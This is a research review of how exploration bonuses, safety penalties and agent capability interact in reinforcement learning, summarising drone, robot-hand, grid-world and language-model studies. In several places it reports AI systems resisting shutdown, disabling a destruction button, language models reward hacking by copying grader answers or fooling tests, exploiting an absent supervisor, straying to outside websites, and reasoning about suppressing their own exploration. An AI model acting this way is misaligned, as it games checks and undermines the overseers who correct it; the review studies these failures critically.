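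Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, did measure the effect of a related idea, using a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle to a target. In a continuous world without noise, an agent has infinitely many distinguishable outcomes, so they replaced the number of outcomes with the volume of space that the drone could reach without crashing. The reward at each step was

task reward × log(c × reachable volume)

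A drone flying fast towards a wall has a small reachable volume because it cannot stop in time. The reward turns negative when this volume falls below 1/c, so a smaller c makes the drone keep more room around itself.

Over 100 maps, a drone trained on the task reward alone succeeded 82% of the time. Adding the extra term raised success to 89% with c = 10, 92% with c = 1 and 99% with c = 0.5. The safest drone took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.56 seconds for the drone trained on the task reward alone.

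Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with other safety methods, so an ordinary collision penalty might have worked just as well. The method also needs a suitable time horizon. If the drone looks too far ahead, every path it samples may end in a crash, and if it looks only a moment ahead, it learns little about the danger. Daubt and Redder suggest using the time the drone takes to stop from full speed.

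Low empowerment indicates danger only to the agent itself. Breaking a vase, for example, doesn't reduce the robot's options and may even open a new path. Empowerment also falls to zero both when the robot breaks in a fall down the stairs and when someone switches it off. A robot that learns to avoid low empowerment would have a reason to avoid being switched off as well as falling, unless the designer made an exception for shutdown.

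### When one person's control costs another's

An agent can also earn a bonus for increasing someone else's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise the effective empowerment of a simulated user who shared a space with a simulated bystander. The user and bystander walked to goals on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes, and the assistant could move the boxes. For comparison, the team trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

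Neither kind of assistant earned anything for the bystander's empowerment. The team measured it after training, looking three steps ahead, and counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less than it would have had with an assistant acting at random. They tested 100 layouts for each set of powers:

| What the assistant could do | Disempowering layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment | Disempowering layouts when it inferred the user's goal |
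|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues also prove that a certain condition guarantees disempowerment. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense than the random assistant does. If each such action costs the bystander at least δ, and the bystander gains at most ε in other ways, the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ > ε. The condition depends on the assistant's policy as well as the layout, which fits the last row of the table, where the rates were 27% and 96% on the same layouts.

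An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up occupying the bystander's goal. In other cases, an assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that empowerment maximisers had less reason to do this because their calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random.

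Giving the assistant more powers did not steadily increase disempowerment. Yang and colleagues call these powers capability, but they varied what the assistant could do, not how well it optimised its reward.

The percentages are probably a poor measure of how often real assistants would disempower people, because the program that generated the layouts placed boxes around the user so that the user needed help. The assistant was also compared with one that moves at random, which would sometimes free a trapped bystander, so failing to free the bystander can count as disempowerment.

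### Rewarding everyone's power

The simplest correction is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

With a simple sum, a large gain for one person can still outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a reward that limits this. They measure each person's power, I, by the range of goals that the person could attain, so someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of success has log₂ k bits. They then combine everyone's power as

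P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with two bits each give P = 1. If one has four bits and the other has none, the sum is unchanged but P falls to −0.09. With ξ = 2, taking one person's last bit is never worthwhile if the only gains go to three other people who start with one bit each.

The measure also accounts for human error, which channel capacity does not. In the paper's models, the AI avoids offering people more options than they can handle and sometimes asks for confirmation before acting.

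Rewarding an AI for human power does not remove the shutdown problem. If people can do more with the AI's help, destroying the AI permanently reduces their power. Heitzig and Potham show in a simple model that, for most settings, the AI would disable a button that destroys it. It would leave a pause button working unless people were too likely to use either button or would lose too much power during a pause.

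They also warn that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain their goals, and might gain more power for itself than it gives to humans. Their results are theoretical and depend on a good model of the world and human behaviour. A poor model could make the AI believe it was empowering people when it wasn't.

### Estimates for language model agents

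Researchers have also used empowerment to evaluate agents that were not trained to seek it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proves that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on a person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's behaviour covers all states evenly, that every state is eventually reachable and that the horizon is long enough.

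In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tested whether empowerment also tracks the performance of language models that browse websites and use software tools. Their method trains networks to predict how likely a later observation is, with and without the agent's action as input. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the estimated empowerment. In two simple games where they could calculate the true value, the rank correlation between estimated and true empowerment was between 0.80 and 0.94.

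Empowerment was less consistently linked with performance. On WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, empowerment rose with task reward in three of four domains, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. It did not in the shopping domain, where agents also had to reason about prices. The correlation across all four domains combined was 0.39.

In a test of airline customer service, three Qwen2.5 models had estimated empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, from smallest to largest, and their rewards also rose with size. In the retail version, where all three failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment. They made up a variety of invalid tool calls, and the estimate counted the different error messages as control. Song and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

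A high empowerment score can also come from real control that has nothing to do with the task. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, one Qwen model performed poorly but had fairly high empowerment. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit.

Song and colleagues also removed WebArena's automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that agents had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative average reflects estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring agents for jumps in estimated empowerment, which could reveal when an agent gains access to something important.

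None of these agents earned a reward for empowerment. If a designer used the same estimate as an exploration bonus, an agent could earn it by finding an administrator's password or by making a long series of invalid tool calls.

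## What changes as agents grow more capable

A more capable agent could do either more harm or less to earn an exploration bonus. Suppose the robot with the vase gets a better camera, a larger network and more training. It can now reach shelves it used to miss and distinguish situations that used to look the same. Each new situation may carry its own bonus, and some of these situations involve breaking things. The robot should also be quicker to find any exploit the designer overlooked.

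On the other hand, the robot should get used to the room sooner, so a novelty bonus would fade earlier. It should also predict safety penalties more accurately, which would help if it had been breaking things because it underestimated the danger.

The balance between exploration bonuses and safety penalties depends partly on whether the bonus fades as the agent learns. If noise sustains the bonus, a stronger agent cannot exhaust it and may become better at collecting it. Caron and colleagues note that a persistent bonus may pull the final policy away from the best one.

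Some evidence supports the optimistic predictions. *SB-TRPO* (2025) presents a safe-learning algorithm whose reward and safety kept improving with longer training, even in a run 125% longer than usual, while the algorithms it was compared with levelled off. That fits the idea that more training improves cost prediction, although the agents had no exploration bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tried a novelty bonus on a language model that searches for documents. The model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before training, so the bonus had little to add. A hardware conflict stopped that run at step 700 of 1,000.

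### More harmful states, more harmful visits

With a count-based bonus of weight β and a penalty of p per visit, visiting a harmful state yields a net reward up to about the (β/p)²th visit. If the agent can reach K harmful states and counts each one separately, the limit on all such visits together is

K × (β/p)²

With β = 1 and p = 0.1, the limit is 100 visits for one harmful state and 5,000 in total for 50. To keep the total at 100, the designer would have to raise the penalty in proportion to √K, so 25 harmful states would require a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

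A weak agent may stay well below the limit of 5,000 harmful visits that yield a net reward. If it finds only three of the 50 states, it can make at most 300 such visits. A stronger agent that finds all 50 could make all 5,000.

K can also grow even when nothing in the room changes. Suppose the robot divides the floor into squares and treats a breakage in each square as a different state. If a better camera lets it halve the width of the squares, each one becomes four, and the limit quadruples. Better recognition could have the opposite effect, because a robot that learns to treat all broken vases as alike would have only one harmful state to get used to.

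If the penalty is larger than β, visiting a harmful state lowers the agent's total reward, however many such states there are, unless the harm gives it access to other new places. With a bonus of 0.1 per spot and a penalty of 0.5, a robot that can reach only four of the six spots behind the vase would lose 0.1 by breaking it, while a robot that can reach all six would gain 0.1. A small improvement in navigation could therefore lead a robot that had left the vase intact to break it.

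Faster learning mainly changes when the harm happens. A robot that makes all 5,000 harmful visits early in training does as much damage as one that spreads them out.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied agents' capability while including both an exploration bonus and a safety penalty in the reward, so the evidence on how the three interact is indirect.

Some studies have combined the bonus with a safety term at a single level of capability. *ActSafe* (2024) used a bonus for epistemic uncertainty together with safety constraints on simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, and found that the bonus was crucial for solving them safely. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) penalised a robot for hard impacts and gave it a bonus when the size of the penalty differed from its prediction. One purpose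 of this bonus was to offset part of the penalty so that the robot would not avoid all contact, so a designer may want the bonus to erode the penalty slightly.

A direct test would be to train weak and strong agents, each with and without the bonus, while keeping the penalty fixed. Suppose the weak agent breaks 10 vases without the bonus and 12 with it, while the strong agent breaks 5 without it and 11 with it. The strong agent does less harm in both conditions, but the bonus adds 6 breakages instead of 2, so erosion is worse. Comparing only the agents trained with the bonus would show harm falling from 12 to 11 and would not reveal the increase in erosion.

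### Sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues' agents

In the closest systematic study of capability, published in 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, agents trained on five of the nine flawed rewards earned less of the intended reward.

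They also checked other kinds of capability, each in one simulation:

- **Training steps.** In *Riverraid*, the flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training first raised the intended reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not done so.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulation, where finer control lowered the intended reward, the team varied it by rounding a car's acceleration more or less coarsely.
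- **Observation fidelity.** In the pandemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. The intended reward fell slightly.

For four of the nine proxy rewards, the intended reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic behind it a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because cars on the highway didn't have to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car couldn't finish their commute.

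Tests on smaller agents would have given little warning of this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

An exploration bonus could cause a similar jump, for example when the robot becomes able to reach all six spots behind the vase. However, of the four underweighted concerns, only lane changes led to a bad policy as networks grew. Greater capability sometimes helped. When *Riverraid* agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, those with larger networks usually flew better and scored more points, which was the intended reward. A few found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

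### Shortcuts taken by language models

In a more recent study, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models with software tools multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as copying answers from the grader's files. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Skill at the tasks did not predict how often a model took shortcuts. The two most successful models completed 88.5% and 87.9% of tasks, but one never took a shortcut and the other did so 11.8% of the time.

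Training may affect how often models take shortcuts more than capability does. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base and found a shortcut rate of 13.9% for the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, against 0.6% for the other. All 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, including models that had taken none on the easier versions. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become attractive when they are simpler than the honest solution. If so, a more capable model might take fewer shortcuts on a given task but start taking them again on harder ones.

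Other benchmarks show some improvement. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse a model's code does on hidden tests than on tests the model can see. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time across developers, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, more capable ones took shortcuts less often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, architecture and prompting.

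In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed one 14-billion-parameter model as it trained on programming problems with tests it could fool in three ways. The share of solutions that were correct peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%. The model began cheating frequently around step 164, about 60 steps after it became able to explain how a cheat would work.

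After the model had learned to cheat, the team also switched a copy of it to tests without the flaws, and its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. If harmful behaviour learned for a bonus persists in the same way, an agent could return to it quickly whenever the bonus makes it worthwhile again.

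None of these studies gave the models an exploration bonus, so they can show how capability affects the exploitation of flawed rewards but not how it affects erosion.

### Larger models in small grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) came closest to a combined test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to move around small grids drawn in text. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the dangers. The training method compared several attempts at the same grid and reinforced the better ones.

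In a grid called Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. A hidden score counts the punishment either way. Models of all four sizes learned to exploit the supervisor's absence. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs earned a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures, but the gap between them, which reflects the punishments it avoided, was still about 15. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14 billion, but the difference is not visible in these rounded figures.

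In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50.

Island Navigation has no hidden score, because its reward already measures safety. Most models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode. They misidentified water as the goal, and dying quickly lost less reward than wandering for a long time. One run at 14 billion parameters reached the real goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs of that size did not do so reliably. In the fourth grid, where the layout changed between training and testing, the trained models did well.

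Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models explored too little. A language model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy almost at once, so it settles on that strategy before trying anything else. They tried several remedies:

- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts did not change the outcome.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration made the model try more things at first, but it still settled on the unsafe shortcut once it found it.
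- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two did not help.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's choice of words, made no difference to the unsafe strategies at a weight of 0.01. At 0.1, the model produced incoherent text.

The entropy bonus probably failed because random changes to individual words rarely add up to a different plan. The agent has to follow a different route for many steps to find the goal on the island.

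Too little exploration explains the failure in Island Navigation well, because the safe policy there also earns the most reward. It is a less convincing explanation for the other two failures. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is absent, so an agent that had tried the safe path would still have reason to abandon it. In Boat Race, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the grids earned about 24 in reward, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth, so more exploration would have given the trained models little reason to switch.

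Çağatan and Zhao do not report how the entropy bonus worked at each model size, so their results don't show whether capability changes the bonus's effect on harm.

Another of their tests shows how a more capable model could lose safety that a weaker one had only by accident. In a grid with a tile that shuts the agent down, the same large model scored well because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect and walked onto it. A model that identified the tile correctly might have avoided it.

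### Agents that have to try everything

If agents kept improving until they could learn to do well anywhere, they might have to do very dangerous things along the way. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard if nothing could get it out.

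Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent, any event you name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

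The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying every plan. Suppose it has tried some plan ten times and nothing good has happened. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up on the plan. The same argument applies after any number of attempts.

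Now suppose the plan has at least a probability ε of causing the event each time. The chance that the event has still not happened after m attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ᵐ

With ε = 0.001, this probability is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000. It approaches zero because the agent never stops trying.

The theorem depends on some strong assumptions. The agent must be unable to rule out any computable environment in advance. The true environment must offer no way to get near-maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An event counts as accessible only if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan has a probability of at least ε of causing the event within a set number of steps. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

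The theorem includes no exploration bonus, and a finite safety penalty would not prevent the result. The agent still has to check whether the next attempt at the harmful plan will bring maximal reward, however heavily the designer penalises that plan.

But the theorem doesn't show that practical agents are doomed. They train for a limited time, aren't guaranteed to learn every possible environment, and may stop exploring long before they have tried everything. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the event could take longer than the agent runs. An event can also become inaccessible for a harmless reason. For example, the robot may never break the vase if someone moves it to a locked room.

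Greater intelligence does not force an agent to explore forever. AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give a simpler example. An agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or test an action that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will never give that reward. By their calculation, another test is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops testing. It may miss a better reward, but it avoids the endless experiments that make asymptotically optimal agents dangerous.

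Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. This approach is safe only if the mentor can avoid disasters.

### Exploration that no bonus pays for

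Setting the exploration bonus to zero does not necessarily stop an agent from exploring. *Exploring Safe Exploration* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. A robot that looks behind a sofa to find the dock explores within an episode, because what it learns helps it earn more reward in the same run. If it tries a bad route now so that training can improve its policy for later runs, it explores across episodes. Hubinger argues that the first kind arises naturally from the task reward, while designers usually have to encourage the second.

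A capable agent might explore on purpose even when this causes harm. Suppose a robot can break a vase to open a shorter route, at a penalty of 0.5, and the route would increase its reward by 0.01 on every later trip in the same run. Ignoring discounting, breaking the vase increases total reward if more than 50 trips remain. An agent that plans further ahead or makes better use of what it learns has more reason to do this. The penalty still discourages the harm, but lowering β, the weight on the exploration bonus, would not help because the decision doesn't depend on the bonus.

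Hubinger also suggests that an agent aware of its own training could have a reason to explore across episodes, though he calls this a tricky question. Ordinary training rewards what happens within an episode, so it is unclear why an agent would learn to give up reward now for reward in later episodes. The distinction between current and later episodes may also matter less over time. Aray, who worked on *Safety Gym*, expects episode boundaries to become obsolete, since people learn without them.

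Hubinger argues that an agent with a goal of its own will explore to get better at pursuing that goal, but not to help people discover that the goal is wrong. For example, a robot whose goal is to reach anything green would have no reason to test whether its designers meant the dock.

There is little direct evidence about deliberate exploration so far. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play a series of text games in which it was possible to cheat. Some models took several games to discover how, and once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. This shows that experience can lead a model to an exploit, but not that the model was looking for one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes measuring a model's curiosity beyond its assigned task, partly by counting how often it chooses to explore when exploring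 has a downside.

A model could also explore less than its designers intend. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about how they are trained.

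## Setting the ratio of bonus to penalty

The simplest remedy for erosion is to lower β, the weight on the exploration bonus, or raise λ, the weight on the cost, until the agent explores enough without doing much harm. A good ratio is hard to find because the bonus shrinks during training and the penalty does not. For example, a count-based bonus that starts at ten times the penalty falls to a tenth of it by the 10,000th visit to a harmful state.

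*An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual options for β: keep it fixed, shrink it on a schedule, or adapt it during training. Shrinking β makes the ratio fall even faster, since the bonus is already fading.

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) measured how much the weight matters by training agents in two small worlds with nine bonus weights between 0.01 and 100. They separately varied how quickly the bonus faded. In one world, a hallway where the agent had to stop at a goal instead of exploring further, agents learned nothing significant if the weight was very large or very small, and even small changes could decide whether they learned at all.

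The right weight also depends on the task. In *PC-MLP* (2021), a weight of 1 was too small for Mountain Car, where the agent stayed near its starting point, probably to avoid the penalty for running the motor. In tasks with frequent rewards, the same weight was too large, and the agent explored at the expense of the task. Both studies gave agents small penalties for their actions, but neither measured harm.

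Engineers usually choose the weights on the bonus and the penalty by trying many values. If the agent trains in the real world, runs with a poor ratio may do damage.

Schäfer and colleagues made the choice of bonus weight less critical by training two policies. An exploring policy earns the bonus, while a task policy learns from the same experience using only the task reward. The task policy learned well over a wider range of bonus weights than a single policy did. A designer could add the safety penalty to the task policy's reward, where no bonus would offset it. But the exploring policy would still collect the experience, so the penalty would do little to prevent harm during training.

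### How normalisation changes the ratio

Many training programs rescale rewards before learning from them, so the effective ratio can differ from the one the engineer chose. One common method divides the bonus by a running standard deviation, which measures how much recent bonuses vary. If all the bonuses shrink tenfold, their standard deviation eventually does too, so the rescaled bonus stays about the same size and the penalty would still have to outweigh it.

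Rescaling also makes published weights hard to reuse. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) lists weights for two well-known bonuses that range from 0.000003 in one video game to 100 in another. Only some of the programs that used these weights normalised the bonus first.

Other programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) warns that a very large bonus can then become almost constant, so it no longer guides the agent towards new states. Clipping can also weaken a penalty. If the limits are −1 and 1, a net reward of −5 has the same effect as one of −1.

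Programs that train language models often normalise the advantage, an estimate of how much better an attempt was than average. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Adding the bonus and penalty together before this step preserves their ratio. The size of the whole update can still change, because the reward that varies most has the largest effect on the denominator. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounted for 91% of the total variation. A penalty that varied this much would also shrink the part of the update that comes from the task reward.

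*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. This preserves distinctions that GRPO can lose, but it changes the ratio of bonus to penalty. Suppose two of four attempts are harmless and earn no bonus, while the other two each earn a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5. GRPO adds the rewards first, giving totals of 0 and −0.3. These normalise to +1 for the harmless attempts and −1 for the harmful ones, so training discourages the harm. Normalising separately gives the harmful attempts +1 for the bonus and −1 for the penalty. With equal weights these cancel, and training no longer discourages the harm. The result would be the same if the bonus had faded from 0.2 to 0.002.

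*BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that two attempts with the same total reward can receive different advantages when a program normalises each reward separately.

### Penalties that stop exploration

If the penalty is too strong, the agent may stop exploring before it finds the task reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues produced this effect with a very small penalty. Their agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same for the rest of the run, so the agent could learn it by trial and error. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, and in one version the penalty for each step off the path was 1/128.

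The agents used six kinds of neural network, five of them with a memory. With no penalty and no exploration bonus, they succeeded in 6% to 20% of runs. With the penalty, none of the six kinds ever reached the goal in 20 million steps of training. The agents stayed until time ran out in places where they could not fall.

The penalty was too small to justify this. The penalty for fourteen falls would total only 0.11, so an agent that reached the goal one time in five would still do better. The agents had failed to find a policy that would have earned more under the existing reward.

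Malegaonkar and colleagues then added one of two bonuses. E3B pays at every step, and pays more for observations unlike those earlier in the run. NovelD pays only for first visits within a run, and only when the new state is sufficiently novel. For two of the networks, they also reported how often the agent fell:

| Network | Bonus | Falls per run | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | None | 0 | 0% |
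| GRU | E3B | 14.0 | 22% |
| GRU | NovelD | 6.1 | 16% |
| GatedDeltaNet | None | 0 | 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | E3B | 7.0 | 63% |
| GatedDeltaNet | NovelD | 6.7 | 66% |

Both bonuses increased the penalised behaviour while the penalty stayed the same, which is the pattern of erosion. However, a fall in this game does no real harm, and the agents could not have learned the path without risking some falls.

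Comparing the networks also gives a hint of how capability affects falls. With E3B, the more successful network fell half as often as the other, perhaps partly because reaching the goal ended its runs sooner, while with NovelD the two fell about equally often.

E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, while NovelD's averaged only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus can get the agent moving again without being larger than the penalty. The averages don't establish this, because NovelD concentrates its bonus on a few steps. If it gave a bonus on one step in ten, each bonus would average three times the penalty.

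A similar penalty on movement did not stop agents from exploring in a second environment, where they had to remember an object and choose the matching one at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agents having nowhere to wait without a penalty, but their description of the set-up includes an action that carries no penalty. Another possible reason is that guessing at the junction earned the reward half the time, so the agents had already found a reason to move.

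### Teaching a robot hand to press gently

*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trap in robotics and a bonus designed to escape it without making violent contact worthwhile. In these 2019 experiments, a five-fingered robot hand with touch sensors in its fingertips had to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. Success earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. The team trained policies in simulation and then repeated the experiments on a real hand.

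They penalised impact, which they defined as the increase in force from one time step to the next:

m = max(0, next force − present force)

A robot therefore pays for a sudden blow but not for holding a steady force. Some impact is necessary to touch anything, so the team also defined an acceptability function, a(m), which is close to 1 for small impacts and close to 0 for large ones:

a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

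penalty = (1 − a(m)) × m

The penalty is 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and 4.99 for 5 newtons. Reaching 5 newtons in a single step therefore incurs a penalty far larger than the task reward. Building up to 5 newtons in five equal steps incurs a total penalty of 0.60, which leaves a net reward of 0.40 if one finger presses and later rewards are not discounted.

A gentle press should therefore score higher than no contact at all. But agents trained with the penalty and no bonus never succeeded, because they received the penalty before they found the task reward and learned to avoid touching anything. Agents without the penalty learned quickly but hit the block hard.

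### General surprise and curiosity about the penalty

The team first tried a general surprise bonus. Five networks learned to predict the hand's next position, movement and touch readings, and the agent earned more when they had rated the outcome less likely. When the bonus was the agent's only reward, the largest impact in a run was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty reduced this to between 0 and 5 newtons, but the agent mostly explored unusual hand positions and made little contact with the block.

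The paper reports that in the block task, agents with a general surprise bonus became trapped in avoiding contact, as penalty-only agents did, and did not learn the task. These results do not support the abstract's claim that a surprise bonus avoids this failure. A few agents with general surprise may have succeeded occasionally, since a chart of impacts during successful runs leaves out only the agents with no bonus. On the real hand, agents with general surprise did not learn to press the block either.

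The bonus that worked rewarded curiosity about the impact penalty. A separate set of networks predicted the size of the penalty, and the agent earned a bonus when the actual penalty differed from their prediction. The bonus applied only when there was a penalty, so the agent had to touch something to earn it.

The team warned that raw surprise could make high forces acceptable. If the networks had rarely seen a violent impact, their surprise might be large enough to cancel the penalty. To prevent this, the team applied a second acceptability function to the size of the penalty, p. The bonus and penalty together became

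a(p) × surprise − (1 − a(p)) × p

As the penalty grows, a(p) falls from near 1 to near 0, and the agent goes from receiving nearly the full surprise bonus to receiving nearly the full penalty.

In one of the team's settings, a(p) falls to one half at a penalty of 2. Suppose a violent impact brings a penalty of 5 and a surprise of 8. Subtracting the penalty from the surprise would give a net reward of 3, but the formula gives −4.97. A gentler impact with the same surprise and a penalty of 1 would earn 6.93. The violent impact would become worthwhile only if its surprise exceeded about 2,000. The ratio of bonus to penalty therefore falls as the harm increases.

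With this bonus, simulated agents learned to press the block about as quickly as agents with no penalty, and did so gently. The team then made the block fragile, so that an impact above 3 newtons broke it, ended the run and brought a penalty of 0.5, while success brought a reward of 5. Agents with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then learned to avoid it. Agents with curiosity about the penalty learned this task fastest. They also did best on the real hand, where the team trained three agents for each method on each task.

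The design still requires tuning the penalty at which a(p) falls to one half. The team notes that raising this value makes the task easier to learn but increases the average impact. They did not try a smaller impact penalty on its own, so the experiments don't show whether simply tuning its weight would have worked as well.

### A price on resetting the agent's needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested how large a penalty must be to stop an agent from exploiting a limited bonus. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, up to a maximum of 1. The agent earned a reward when these needs fell, measured by

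D = (need 1)² + (need 2)² + (need 3)²

The reward at each step was the drop in D, so it was negative when a need grew and D rose. Over a whole run, these rewards added up to the starting value of D minus its final value. Since D started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and could not fall below zero, the agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of 80 runs without it, using the same random seeds. In a second grid world, it learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

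The reset action did not make abandoning the task worthwhile. A run that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75. The shortest solutions in DoorKey took a median of 17 steps. A solution of that length would earn about 0.98 from the task alone, and the agent could also satisfy its needs along the way. In the settings tested with the reset action, Metoyer found solutions on 200 sampled layouts worth at least 1.46 after discounting. The best of these used the reset once or twice and then completed the task. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

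The agents therefore failed because they did not learn the task. In the last tenth of training, their actions were typically still almost as varied as random ones. Most agents reached the goal by chance at some point, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already collects most of the 0.75, and that frequent rewards from resetting make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

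Metoyer next charged the agent for each reset, using the setting where needs grew by 1/160 per step:

| Price per reset | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 | Median share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

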